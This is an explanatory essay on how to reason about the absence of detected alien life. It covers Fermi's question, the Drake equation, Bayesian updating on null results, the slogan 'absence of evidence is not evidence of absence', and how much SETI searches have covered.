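# Reasoning about the absence of aliens: absence of evidence, degrees of certainty and expected value

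## The question and the concepts needed to answer it

As of late 2026, nobody has confirmed a detection of life beyond Earth, or of any technology that people did not build. What we should conclude from that depends partly on what astronomers' instruments could have detected. It also depends on more general questions about how much failing to find something should lower our confidence that it exists, and when it makes sense to keep looking. Alien life is a good test case for these questions because it may be common, rare or absent, and searches have covered only a small part of the places where it might be.

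NASA's *Life, Here and Beyond* states that no life has been found beyond Earth and that there is no evidence of an alien visit. BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *I'm very optimistic there's life out there* (2026) reported the same in October 2026. Space Daily's *After nearly 70 years of searching, humanity has found no confirmed evidence* (2026) lists findings that come closer, though neither is a confirmed detection: potential biosignatures (features that living things might have left) in a Martian rock, and disputed chemistry on a planet 124 light-years away. According to NASA, that planet, K2-18 b, is nearly nine times as massive as Earth, and researchers have found what may be dimethyl sulfide there, a molecule that marine life produces on Earth.

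Reports of strange objects in Earth's skies have not produced one either. The US government calls these objects unidentified anomalous phenomena, or UAP, and in May 2026 the Pentagon began to publish its files on them. Anderson (2026), in *Pentagon UAP files part 8*, found no proof in the eight batches published up to 20 November that aliens exist or that their craft visit Earth. The All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO), which investigates sightings for the Pentagon, had reached a similar position two years earlier. In its *Consolidated Annual Report on UAP* (2024), AARO traced 118 cases to balloons, birds, drones and the like, closed another 174 in much the same way, and reported no evidence of extraterrestrial beings or technology. Many cases stayed open, but failing to identify an object does not show that it was alien.

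### Fermi's question

The puzzle is usually named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who raised it over lunch at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, probably in the summer of 1950. On the way to lunch, Fermi, Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York had talked about flying saucers and a *New Yorker* cartoon of little green men stealing the city's trash cans. Later, in the middle of a conversation about something else, Fermi asked, "Where is everybody?" The others laughed and understood that he meant extraterrestrials.

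Fermi never published anything on the subject. Everything known about the lunch comes from Jones's *Where Is Everybody?*, a 1985 Los Alamos report that reproduces letters from the three surviving witnesses. Each witness worded the question slightly differently, Teller remembered about eight people at the table where the others remembered four, and York thought the year was probably 1951. Jones settled on 1950 because the cartoon appeared in May of that year. Only York recalled that Fermi then multiplied the probability of earthlike planets by the probability of life on them, and so on up to high technology, and concluded that visitors should have come "long ago and many times over". Since they had not, perhaps interstellar flight was impossible, or never worth the effort, or civilisations did not last long enough to manage it.

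People now tend to treat the question as an argument that there are no aliens, and call it "the Fermi paradox". *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (Gray, 2016) objects that Fermi doubted whether anyone could travel between the stars, not whether aliens might exist. This reading relies heavily on a part of York's letter that York told Jones to discount because his memory was hazy. Gray's narrower point holds up better. None of the three witnesses remembered Fermi suggesting that aliens do not exist or that their absence was paradoxical.

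Gray traces that argument, "they are not here; therefore they do not exist", to the astrophysicist Michael Hart, who published it in 1975. Hart reasoned that any intelligent beings elsewhere in the Galaxy would eventually have achieved space travel and colonised the Galaxy. He estimated that this would have taken only a few million years, a short time beside the Galaxy's age. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler replaced the colonists with intelligent machines that copy themselves, and soon afterwards he concluded that humans are probably the only intelligent species in the universe. Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler in 1981 when he cut off the following year's money for NASA's programme in SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

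### What "aliens" can mean

Hart's conclusion was about one galaxy and Tipler's was about all of them, though both began from the same observation, that there are no aliens here. The word "aliens" makes the slide from one to the other easy, because it covers at least five separate hypotheses:

- microbes, living or extinct, elsewhere in the Solar System;
- microbes on the planets and moons of other stars;
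- near aliens, meaning advanced aliens or their probes on or around Earth;
- technological civilisations elsewhere in the Milky Way;
- technological civilisations anywhere else in the observable universe, the part from which light has had time to reach us.

An alien probe orbiting Earth would also be alien technology in the Milky Way and in the observable universe. So anyone who thinks there is a 5% chance of near aliens has to allow at least a 5% chance of alien technology somewhere in the universe. For denials, the implication is reversed: "there are no aliens anywhere" implies "there are no aliens around Earth", but not the other way round. The first claim is stronger, meaning that it rules out more, and it needs far more to justify it.

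The lack of evidence counts most heavily against aliens near Earth. Their craft would be within reach of radar, cameras and billions of people, and if they made no effort to hide, somebody would probably have good evidence by now. Civilisations elsewhere in the Milky Way are harder to detect, since someone on Earth has to point the right instrument at the right star, at the right frequency and the right moment. Gray noted that radio searches had covered a small fraction of the usable spectrum and that most surveys looked at each position for only minutes. Civilisations in other galaxies are even harder to detect because signals weaken with distance, as Howells (2025) pointed out in *The Fermi Paradox*. Signals also take time to arrive. Light from a galaxy a billion light-years away left it a billion years ago, so an astronomer who sees no sign of aliens there learns nothing about its present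 inhabitants.

Microbes do not send radio signals, so decades of radio silence are almost no evidence about whether simple life exists elsewhere. The relevant evidence comes from rocks, drill samples and the gases in the atmospheres of distant planets, and people have collected little of it. NASA's rovers have established that ancient Mars was warm and wet enough for microbes, but not whether any ever lived there. Systematic surveys of planets around other stars are still to come. In *What if we find nothing?*, Angerhausen, Balbi and colleagues (2025) calculated how many planets future telescopes would have to examine without finding life before astronomers could learn much about how common it is. They arrived at about 20 to 50, on the generous assumption that every observation is beyond doubt.

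A discovery about one hypothesis can change the odds on another. If life began on Mars independently of life on Earth, it began twice around one ordinary star, and NASA takes this as a strong sign that life would be common in the universe. That would not show that technology is common too.

### The Drake equation

York's recollection of Fermi multiplying one probability by the next describes, as Jones remarked, a line of argument that became familiar about a decade later through the astronomer Frank Drake. The Drake equation estimates N, the number of civilisations in the Milky Way that people could detect or contact:

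N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

The seven factors are these:

- R, the number of stars that form in the Galaxy each year;
- fp, the fraction of stars that have planets;
- ne, the average number of habitable planets in each system that has planets;
- fl, the fraction of those planets on which life appears;
- fi, the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence develops;
- fc, the fraction of intelligent civilisations that become detectable;
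- L, the average number of years for which such a civilisation stays detectable.

Multiplying the first six factors gives the rate at which detectable civilisations appear, in civilisations per year. Multiplying that rate by L gives N, the average number present at any one time. If a new civilisation appeared every thousand years and each lasted ten thousand, about ten would be present at once. If each lasted only a hundred years, the Galaxy would have none most of the time. Because N is an average, it need not be a whole number, and a value of 1 does not mean that exactly one civilisation is present.

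The equation, which the SETI astronomer Jill Tarter called "a wonderful way to organize our ignorance," covers only one hypothesis from the list, technology in the Milky Way, although its first four factors also bear on microbes. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) treat "alone in the Milky Way" and "alone in the observable universe" as different questions with different probabilities. They also point out that some of the equation's inputs are much better known than others. Astronomers know R and fp fairly well, but fl and fi are extremely uncertain, so estimates of N vary enormously.

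### Credence and Bayes' rule

Expressing uncertainty in numbers takes a little probability theory. A person's credence in a claim is their degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks Mars is as likely as not to have microbes has a credence of 0.5. A person's credence before taking a piece of evidence into account is the prior, and their credence afterwards is the posterior. The likelihood is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, and it is used to update the prior to the posterior.

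It is easy to mix up the likelihood with the posterior. The probability that a card is red, given that it is the ace of hearts, is 1. The probability that it is the ace of hearts, given that it is red, is 1 in 26. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, uses the second of these to introduce Bayes' theorem, which connects the two quantities. For a hypothesis H and an observation O,

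Pr(H given O) = Pr(O given H) × Pr(H) / Pr(O)

The same formula holds for the rival hypothesis, that H is false. Dividing one formula by the other gets rid of Pr(O), which is usually the hardest term to estimate, and leaves the rule in its most convenient form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.2 is the same as odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if H is true divided by its probability if H is false.

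Suppose someone wakes up and wonders whether it rained in the night. It rains on one night in five, so the prior odds are 1:4. The pavement outside is wet, which happens after nine in ten rainy nights and, because of street cleaning, after one in ten dry nights. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and the posterior odds are 9:4, a credence of 9/13, or about 0.69. In a desert town where it rains on one night in a hundred, the wet pavement would be equally strong evidence, but it would raise the odds only from 1:99 to 1:11, a credence of about 0.08. As Stephens points out more generally, an observation can raise the probability of a hypothesis and still leave it very improbable.

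In the case of aliens, the observation is silence. If a given kind of alien does not exist, silence is almost certain, apart from false alarms. If that kind does exist, the probability of silence depends on what the aliens would be doing and how well anyone has looked. That probability is low for nearby aliens who fly in the open and close to 1 for microbes under the ice of a moon in another planetary system. Each hypothesis on the list has its own prior and likelihood ratio, so nobody can do the calculation for "aliens" in general.

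### Expected value

Credences alone do not settle what to do. A small chance of something very valuable can be worth paying for, and the usual way to compare such prospects is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. For example:

A ticket costs $2 and has one chance in 100 of paying $500. Its expected value is 0.01 × $498 + 0.99 × (−$2) = $3.

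The ticket is a good buy at that price, although the buyer will lose money 99 times out of 100.

### A slogan and its history

Almost every argument about the missing aliens includes the sentence "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." In this debate it is most closely associated with the astronomer Carl Sagan, who also seems to have been the first to put Fermi's question into print, in a 1963 footnote. Stephens relates that Sagan used the sentence in 1996 against people who argue that there is no intelligent life on other planets because there is no evidence of it. Sagan treated this argument as an example of a broader fallacy, the appeal to ignorance. It would be just as fallacious to conclude that aliens are visiting Earth because nobody has proved that they are not.

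Archaeologists, criminologists and medical statisticians also use the slogan, but its most famous use was by Donald Rumsfeld, the US Secretary of Defense, who applied it to Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction at a press conference at NATO headquarters in Brussels on 6 June 2002. He explained that having no evidence that something exists is different from having evidence that it does not. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq nine months later. Rumsfeld used the slogan to keep a suspicion alive, whereas Sagan had wanted to keep a scientific question open. Philosophers have argued over the slogan since, and one, Jonathan Adler, called it false "in both detail and in spirit."

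## When a failed search counts as evidence

Someone lying awake under a tin roof who hears nothing can conclude that it is not raining hard, because heavy rain would be loud. They cannot conclude anything from the silence about whether there is a storm on Jupiter, because they would not hear one.

### Walton's conditional

In the 1990s, the philosopher Douglas Walton used this difference to build a rule that Stephens restates. An argument from ignorance goes from "I have no evidence that p" to "p is false." It works if one further premise is true: if p were true, I would have evidence of it. The argument then has the form of modus tollens (if p, then q; not q; therefore not p), which is valid whatever p is. If I would have no evidence even if p were true, the conclusion does not follow. Telling a good argument from ignorance from a bad one takes more than reading its wording. It takes some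 knowledge of the world, such as how loud rain is on tin and how far sound travels.

Sherlock Holmes relies on a premise of this kind in "Silver Blaze", a story Adler used as a counterexample to Sagan's slogan. A dog did not bark in the night, though it would have barked at a stranger, so the culprit was somebody the dog knew.

Dugald Bell, the geologist who apparently coined the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", also argued from a lack of evidence. The philosopher Matthew Brewer traces the slogan to an 1895 article by Thomas Sheppard, who credited it to Bell, a fellow geologist. The dispute was about boulders in England that did not match the local rock, which most geologists thought glaciers had carried there. Henry Howorth thought that Danish pirates had brought some of them as anchors, and asked where the moraine was, the bank of rubble that a glacier leaves at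 its furthest point. Sheppard replied that geologists had already identified a possible moraine, and that the lack of one would not have ruled out the ice anyway. Two years later Bell attacked a different theory, that the sea had covered the land and melting ice had floated the boulders in. He objected that a sea that high would have left traces in "innumerable localities", and there were hardly any.

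Premises like Walton's are rarely true without exception. Light rain might not wake anyone, and a dog might sleep through a stranger's visit. In most real cases, we can say only that the evidence would probably have turned up, or might have, so the argument has to be about probabilities.

### Why not finding evidence must lower a credence

Suppose that finding some piece of evidence, E, would raise the probability of a hypothesis, H. Then failing to find E must lower it. To prove this, start from the fact that if H is true, it is true either together with E or without it:

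Pr(H) = Pr(H and E) + Pr(H and not E)

By the definition of conditional probability, this is the same as

Pr(H) = Pr(H given E) × Pr(E) + Pr(H given not E) × Pr(not E)

The prior, Pr(H), is an average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by Pr(E) and Pr(not E), which add up to 1. The prior therefore lies between the posteriors when they differ. If finding E would raise the probability of H, not finding E must lower it, unless E was certain to turn up or certain not to, because one of the weights is then zero.

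For example, a woman has a credence of 0.3 that a fox lives in her garden. She sets up a camera for one night and thinks that a resident fox would have a 50% chance of walking past it. Her probability of getting a picture is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If she gets one, her credence rises to 1. If she does not, it falls to about 0.176. The average of these two credences, weighted by their probabilities of 0.15 and 0.85, is the 0.3 she started with.

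The same averaging determines the size of the fall. The possible rise multiplied by its probability has to equal the possible fall multiplied by its probability, so here 0.7 × 0.15 ≈ 0.124 × 0.85. If the camera had only a 1% chance of catching a resident fox, a picture would still raise her credence from 0.3 to 1, but an empty memory card would lower it only to 0.298. Failing to make an unlikely discovery is therefore weak evidence, even when the discovery itself would be strong evidence.

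Strevens calls a version of this result the "risk principle" in *Objective Evidence and Absence* (2008), which says that any experiment that could confirm a hypothesis could also disconfirm it. People often break this rule without noticing. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* takes an example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. In February 1942 Earl Warren, a future governor of California, testified at a congressional hearing about Japanese-Americans. A questioner pointed out that they had committed no sabotage or espionage so far. Warren replied that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it suggested that they were waiting for a coordinated strike. Sabotage would certainly have raised Warren's suspicion, so its absence should have lowered that suspicion. A secret network of saboteurs might well hold back for a while, but people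 who are not saboteurs are even more likely to commit no sabotage.

Warren's reasoning was partly right, though. Suppose, for illustration, that Warren had started with a credence of 0.8 that there was no network, 0.1 that there was an impatient one that would have struck by then, and 0.1 that there was a patient one that would not have. The quiet months rule out the impatient network. Dividing the remaining credences by their sum, 0.9, gives about 0.89 for no network and 0.11 for a patient one. The credence in a patient network has risen slightly, from 0.1 to 0.11, while the credence in any network has fallen from 0.2 to 0.11. So Warren was entitled to think that any network must be a patient one, but not to become more confident that a network existed.

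### Stephens's three conditions

Stephens uses the same mathematics to argue that absence of evidence is evidence of absence whenever three conditions hold:

- **Uncertainty.** The person is not already certain that H is true. A credence of 1 cannot fall, whatever happens.
- **Genuine evidence.** E is more probable if H is true than if H is false.
- **Total evidence.** The person takes into account everything they know that bears on the matter.

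Stephens's main example is a cabin in the snow. Bear tracks are more likely to be outside if a bear has visited recently than if none has, so someone who looks and sees no tracks should become less confident that a bear came. But if a friend staying at the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, there will be no tracks whether or not a bear came. Clean snow is then equally probable in both cases, so it is not evidence for either. Someone who knows about the friend but forgets to account for them breaks the total-evidence condition and draws a conclusion that the snow does not support.

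A person who never goes outside to look has about zero probability of seeing tracks, whether or not there is a bear, so the genuine-evidence condition fails. Stephens concludes that the argument applies only to people who have searched, and this is one sense in which the slogan is right. If nobody has studied whether a drug has a harmful side effect, the lack of reports is no evidence that the drug is safe.

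Stephens adds that a claim of absence must specify a time period, such as "no bear tracks within the past week". If fresh snow falls on Tuesday night, a search on Wednesday morning can find only tracks made since the snowfall.

People have searched for radio signals from other civilisations, and a signal of the right kind would be more likely if such civilisations existed. Stephens therefore thinks that the failure to find one is evidence against their existence, and that Sagan's slogan is false here. This is correct but modest. As Stephens acknowledges, the argument shows that our credence should fall but not by how much, and other evidence may outweigh it. Sagan may also have meant only that a lack of proof does not logically entail that something is false, which nobody disputes.

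### How far one null result should move a credence

If the friend in the cabin covers the tracks only half the time, clean snow is some evidence against a bear, though less than it would be without the friend. The strength of the evidence depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that a search would have found the thing if it were there.

Call the detection probability d and the prior p, and suppose that the search never gives a false alarm. There are two ways to get a null result. Either the thing exists and the search misses it, which has probability p(1 − d), or there is nothing to find, which has probability 1 − p. These add up to 1 − pd. The posterior is the part of that total that comes from the thing's existing:

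posterior = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

For someone who starts undecided, with p = 0.5, and for someone who starts out nearly convinced, with p = 0.99, a single null result has these effects:

| Detection probability (d) | Posterior if the prior was 0.5 | Posterior if the prior was 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.49975 | 0.98999 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.980 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.090 |

How far a failed search lowers an undecided person's credence depends on how good the search was. With a detection probability of 0.001, the credence barely moves, and "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is nearly true. At 0.5, the credence drops from a half to a third, so the slogan is about half true. At 0.999, the credence drops to about one in a thousand, and the slogan is wrong.

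The person who started at 0.99 ends up with a much higher credence in every row, but the evidence is equally strong for both. This is easier to see with odds, because the formula then becomes

posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − d)

The likelihood ratio of a null result is 1 − d, which does not depend on the prior. So people who disagree about whether something exists can still agree on how much a failed search should count, as long as they agree on d.

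The effects of failed searches on the odds multiply if the searches are independent, meaning that if the thing exists, missing it once does not make missing it again any more likely. Two failed searches with a detection probability of 0.5 each cut the odds that it exists to a quarter of what they were, and it takes about 693 with a detection probability of 0.001 to cut them in half. Repeated searches of the same place are not independent, because if the thing is somewhere else, they will all miss it.

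Occasional false alarms slightly weaken the evidence from a null result. If a search reports a detection with probability f when nothing is there, the likelihood ratio of a null result becomes (1 − d) / (1 − f). With d = 0.5 and f = 0.1, an undecided person's credence falls to 0.357, compared with 0.333 without false alarms. If f equals d, the ratio is 1 and the search provides no evidence, so Stephens's genuine-evidence condition fails in this case too.

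The detection probability d depends on the hypothesis as well as the equipment. Clean snow around the cabin is strong evidence that no bear walked up to the door, weak evidence that no bear lives in the valley, and next to no evidence that there are no bears in the country. People who move from a narrower conclusion to a broader one are using the d of a hypothesis that is easy to test to reject one that is hard to test.

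Yudkowsky briefly applies the argument to aliens. Fossils rarely form, so a gap in the fossil record means little when palaeontologists already have many fossils. But he thinks that never having found anything is a real cause for concern, and that the Fermi paradox arises from it. This conclusion is too quick, because having no positive observations is alarming only if the searches, taken together, had a good chance of producing one. A thousand searches that each had a one-in-a-million chance of success would almost certainly all fail, even if the thing were there.

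### Found fossils and missing fossils

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, worked through the fossil case in detail in a 2009 paper. He measures evidence by the likelihood ratio. If two species descend from a common ancestor, intermediates between them must once have existed, but if they arose separately, intermediates may or may not have existed. Proof that no intermediate ever existed would therefore rule out common ancestry.

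But nobody can observe this directly. Palaeontologists dig and fail to find an intermediate fossil, which is a different and much weaker fact. Sober's analysis depends on distinguishing "E is false" from "I did not observe E". Most creatures never become fossils and most fossils stay in the ground, so an expedition could easily find no intermediates even if they had been common.

A small model shows how lopsided the result is. Suppose that a particular intermediate form certainly existed if the two species share an ancestor, and existed with probability q if they do not. Suppose also that if it existed, the expedition had a probability d of finding one of its fossils. The probability of a find is then d under common ancestry and qd under separate ancestry. The likelihood ratio for a find is

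d / (qd) = 1 / q

and for a failure to find anything it is

(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

With q = 0.1 and d = 0.01, a find favours common ancestry by 10 to 1, but a failure favours separate ancestry by only about 1.009 to 1. This is because d cancels out of the ratio for a find but not for a failure. If fossils were so plentiful that d was 0.9, a failure would favour separate ancestry by about 9 to 1.

Sober concludes that the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false if taken literally, and that people who repeat it must mean that absence of evidence is often only very weak evidence of absence. If so, they are treating very weak evidence as no evidence.

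### Strevens's alternative reading

Strevens finds this interpretation odd because it implies that statisticians promote a slogan they know to be false. If they meant only "very weak evidence", they could say so and avoid giving creationists a rhetorical victory. Strevens proposes that the slogan means absence of evidence is typically not *objective* evidence of absence.

Strevens calls evidence objective when its strength does not depend on the personal judgement of whoever is assessing it. Objectivity in this sense comes in degrees. If an expedition finds a fossil of an intermediate form, scientists may disagree about how likely the find was, but they all agree that it would have been impossible if the form had never existed, so they all agree that the form did exist. If the expedition finds no such fossil, everyone agrees that this would be practically certain if the form never existed.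 But how likely it was if the form did exist depends on where the creatures lived, how many there were, what ate them, and whether the expedition dug in the right place. Different scientists will make different guesses, and each guess gives a different strength of evidence.

Sober thinks the trouble with arguments from absence is that a failed search is weak evidence, whereas Strevens thinks it is that people cannot agree on how strong the evidence is. Two people might both start with a 0.5 probability that the target exists and both accept that a search found nothing. If one thinks the detection probability was 0.01, they end up at 0.4975, and if the other thinks it was 0.9, they end up at 0.09. They share a prior and data but still disagree about whether to give up. Strevens argues that agreeing on the direction of the evidence is "worthless" without some agreement on its size, because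 scientists cannot then choose between "it probably never existed" and "we have not looked nearly hard enough".

Taken to its limit, this reading implies that no amount of fruitless searching is scientific evidence against a thing's existence unless the search has covered every place where it could be. Strevens admits that this is extreme and says the aim is to interpret the slogan, not defend it. The implication seems too extreme to accept. If everyone's estimates of the detection probability lie between 0.001 and 0.01, everyone agrees that a null result is weak evidence, and if they lie between 0.95 and 0.99, everyone agrees that it is strong evidence. Strevens's point matters when reasonable estimates range from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

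Scientists can also narrow the range by studying the search itself. Brewer describes how geologists have tried to do this in dating the start of plate tectonics, the movement of the plates that make up Earth's crust. Their estimates range from about 4 billion years ago to less than 1 billion. Some rocks that seem to form only where plates move are missing from most of the older record, either because they never formed or because erosion destroyed them. The geologist Robert Stern points out that erosion should affect each type of rock differently. If it had removed most of them, their abundances would not rise and fall together over time, but they do. Stern infers that the older rocks would have survived if they had formed. One could reply that something other than erosion destroyed all the types equally, but geologists can investigate that possibility.

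Brewer goes further and argues that geologists should treat missing rocks as evidence even when they had little chance of finding any, because doing so pushes them to test their assumptions about how rocks survive. This is a good reason to investigate, but not to become more confident that plate tectonics began late, because failing to find rocks that were unlikely to be found is still weak evidence, however much useful research it prompts.

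### Epistemic coverage

Most people have never searched for aliens, but they believe that nobody has found any because they would have heard. The central idea in the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's account of this reasoning is epistemic coverage, which means that a person may infer that something has not happened when a source that would have reported it has not done so. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) builds on Goldberg's account.

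Goldberg's five conditions are roughly that the person relies on a source, the source covers the subject reliably, it has had enough time to find out and report, it has not reported anything, and the person would have noticed a report. Someone who says "the Golden Gate Bridge has not collapsed, or I would have heard" normally meets all five. Someone who has spent a month on a boat without a radio does not, and neither does someone who only reads news about football.

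Pedersen and Kallestrup show that where coverage is good enough, not having enough evidence to justify believing p is enough to justify believing that p is false. This result is stronger than that of Stephens, who showed only that a credence should go down. It also requires more of the source, which must, in a high proportion of cases, provide evidence for p when and only when p is true. The source need not be perfect. In December 2012 *Der Spiegel* accidentally published an obituary of George Bush senior, who was still alive, but that is no reason to stop trusting newspapers about who has died.

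If astronomers had confirmed a signal from another civilisation, it would be on every front page, so anyone who reads the news can be confident that they have not. Their failure to find a signal is weaker evidence that no other civilisation exists, because they have searched the Galaxy much less thoroughly than newspapers report news about aliens. The lack of news therefore can't justify the same confidence that nobody is out there, since only the telescope searches could support that claim.

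Doubts about coverage also explain why the lack of public evidence for alien visitors doesn't persuade some people. If a government were concealing what it knew, it would be like the friend who covers the bear tracks, and the lack of evidence would be equally likely with or without visitors. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how likely the concealment is and how well it would work. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of a perfect cover-up should still treat the lack of evidence as strong evidence against visitors whom people would otherwise have noticed.

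### What statisticians mean by the slogan

Doctors know the slogan best from Altman and Bland's 1995 note in the *British Medical Journal*, *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. It discusses clinical trials that find no "statistically significant" difference between two treatments. By convention, a difference is significant if its P value is below 5%. The P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the treatments were equally good. Doctors often called trials without a significant difference "negative", as if they had shown that the treatments were equally good. Altman and Bland argued that such trials were usually too small to show this. They cited a review of 71 trials from 1978 and 1979 without significant results, only 30% of which were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between the treatments.

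Their worst example is a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, a drug called octreotide and an injection procedure called sclerotherapy. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. If the difference they considered worthwhile had been real, the trial would have had a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant result. The investigators still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with a difference in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

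A test with a 5% threshold gives a significant result 5% of the time even when there is no difference, so f was 0.05, the same as d. The null-result formula therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.95, or 1, which means the non-significant result was no evidence against the difference the investigators were looking for. If the trial had been large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting that difference, the ratio would have been 0.10 / 0.95, and the same result would have favoured "no difference of that size" by more than 9 to 1.

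This is why Stephens and the statisticians can both be right. Stephens has in mind searches that had a real chance of success, such as a bear expert looking at fresh snow, and argues that their failure must count for something. Altman and Bland are warning about studies that had almost no chance, such as a trial with 100 patients, but that investigators reported as though they had settled the matter.

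Treating a weak null result as a strong one can lead to deaths. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots, mostly streptokinase, in people who had had a heart attack. Most of the trials were too small to show the benefit, and only five found a significant one. Doctors were slow to recognise the treatment's value, but when researchers combined the trials, they found that it cut deaths by 22%.

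For any report of "no evidence", Altman and Bland advised asking whether anyone collected data and, if so, what range of effects the data still allow. Investigators usually express that range as a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of studies. They now report these intervals routinely but still tend to ignore them. Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022) reviewed 50 trials without statistically significant main results that four leading medical journals published between 2017 and 2020. In 28 of the abstracts, the investigators concluded that the treatments did not differ, and they clearly said that the result was inconclusive in only one.

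Hemming and colleagues discuss a trial that tested whether opening narrowed heart arteries helps people with chest pain exercise for longer. The investigators had planned to detect a gain of 30 seconds over a placebo procedure. They measured a gain of 16.6 seconds, with a confidence interval from a loss of 8.9 seconds to a gain of 42, and concluded that the procedure did not increase exercise time by more than a placebo. But the 30-second gain they had planned to detect was well inside that interval.

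## How much the searches so far could have found

Medical investigators whose trial finds no difference can still report how large a difference would be consistent with their data. Astronomers who find no aliens can similarly calculate the largest number of transmitters they could plausibly have missed. That number depends on which transmitters they could have detected.

### What a radio search covers

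A telescope can find a transmitter only if it observes the right part of the sky at the right time and frequency, and if the transmitter is powerful enough for its distance. The Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia is a 100-metre dish used in several of the largest searches. At the frequencies searchers favour, it sees a circle of sky about 9 arcminutes across, less than a third of the width of the full Moon.

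The power a transmitter needs to be detectable grows with the square of its distance. Astronomers express this power as equivalent isotropic radiated power, or EIRP, which is the power the transmitter would need to look equally bright if it radiated evenly in every direction. The now-defunct radar at the Arecibo Observatory in Puerto Rico transmitted about a megawatt, but its dish focused the beam so tightly that its EIRP was about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The Green Bank Telescope could detect a copy of it up to about 415 light-years away. A transmitter at the centre of the Galaxy would need an EIRP about 4,000 times as high.

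Most searchers look for narrowband signals, whose power is concentrated within a few hertz, because no known natural source emits a signal narrower than about a millionth of its frequency. A signal's frequency drifts as planets spin and orbit, so the software has to track it. The transmitter must also be on and pointing at Earth while the telescope is observing. The share of time it is on and pointing at Earth is its duty cycle.

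The privately funded programme Breakthrough Listen searched 692 nearby stars and found nothing. In *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018) calculated that the search could easily have missed every one-megawatt transmitter radiating in all directions, even if such transmitters filled the space around the Sun at intervals of about a light-year and far outnumbered the stars.

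### The cosmic haystack

Wright and colleagues then combined these requirements into one number, the fraction of a "cosmic haystack" of possible signals that astronomers had searched. The haystack has eight dimensions: three for position in space, and one each for sensitivity, frequency, bandwidth, repetition rate and polarisation (the orientation of the waves). It includes all signals between 10 MHz and 115 GHz that repeat at least once a year and come from transmitters at least as powerful as Arecibo's radar and within about 33,000 light-years.

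The searches they counted had covered 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁸ of this haystack. If the haystack were Earth's oceans, that would be about 8,000 litres, between the volume of a large hot tub and that of a small swimming pool. Two surveys with the Murchison Widefield Array in Australia covered five-sixths of that total in only a few hours of observing, because the telescope sees so much sky at once.

Jill Tarter and colleagues had made a similar comparison in 2010 and arrived at a drinking glass of seawater. Their estimate depended heavily on how long a transmitter lasts. According to *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019), it ranged from 0.07 millilitres if transmitters last a century to 2,100 litres if they last three billion years, and the glass is the geometric mean of the two.

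Both numbers also depend on the limits chosen for the haystack. In the 2018 version, doubling the maximum distance makes the haystack 32 times larger, because the volume of space grows with the cube of the distance and the sensitivity needed grows with its square. *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) credits the method with putting very different searches on a common scale, but criticizes it for leaning heavily towards high frequencies and for giving parts of the haystack where a signal may have almost no chance of being found the same weight as the rest.

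So the haystack fraction would be the probability of detection only if a transmitter were equally likely to be anywhere in the haystack, including the empty space between stars. Wright and colleagues likewise say that, for continuous transmissions from nearby stars, astronomers have searched a share many orders of magnitude higher, and that searching the whole haystack would be necessary only to prove that it contains no needles.

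A survey that began with three pilot nights in 2023 shows how much the choice of where to look can matter. *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (Sheikh, Hort and colleagues, 2026) calculates, using the 2018 method, that the full survey will cover between 5.1 × 10⁻²¹ and 3.1 × 10⁻²⁰ of the haystack, or about 7 to 41 litres of the ocean. It should take the Allen Telescope Array in California about four years. But the team chose which part of the haystack to search by asking when and where somebody who wanted our attention would transmit. Seen from a planet in the plane of Earth's orbit, Earth passes in front of the Sun once a year, and both sides could choose the middle of that passage as the time to signal and listen without ever having communicated. Game theorists call such a choice a Schelling point. To use it, the telescope points directly away from the Sun, where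 two earlier surveys of the whole sky had probably spent 0.0004% of their time.

The pilot nights found nothing. The full survey could detect a transmitter like Arecibo's out to between 32 and 79 light-years. If the guess about Schelling points is right, the small volume searched is worth far more than its size suggests.

### From null results to an upper limit

Searchers can ask what fraction of stars could have a transmitter that their searches missed, instead of how much of the haystack they have covered. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches with the Green Bank Telescope* (Margot, 2026) gives the standard calculation.

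Suppose that a fraction f of stars have a transmitter strong enough for the telescope to detect. The software recognises such a signal with probability η, the efficiency of the pipeline, and the transmitter is on and pointing at Earth for a share D of the time. One observation of one star then has a probability fηD of finding something. The probability that n independent observations all find nothing is

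(1 − fηD)ⁿ

The larger f is, the smaller this probability. The upper limit is the value of f at which it has fallen to 1 − CL, where CL is the confidence level, usually 95%. Setting the two equal and solving for f gives

f = (1 − (1 − CL)^(1/n)) / (ηD)

At 95% confidence, this fraction is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When n is large, that is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the software misses nothing and the transmitters are always on, the upper limit is 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

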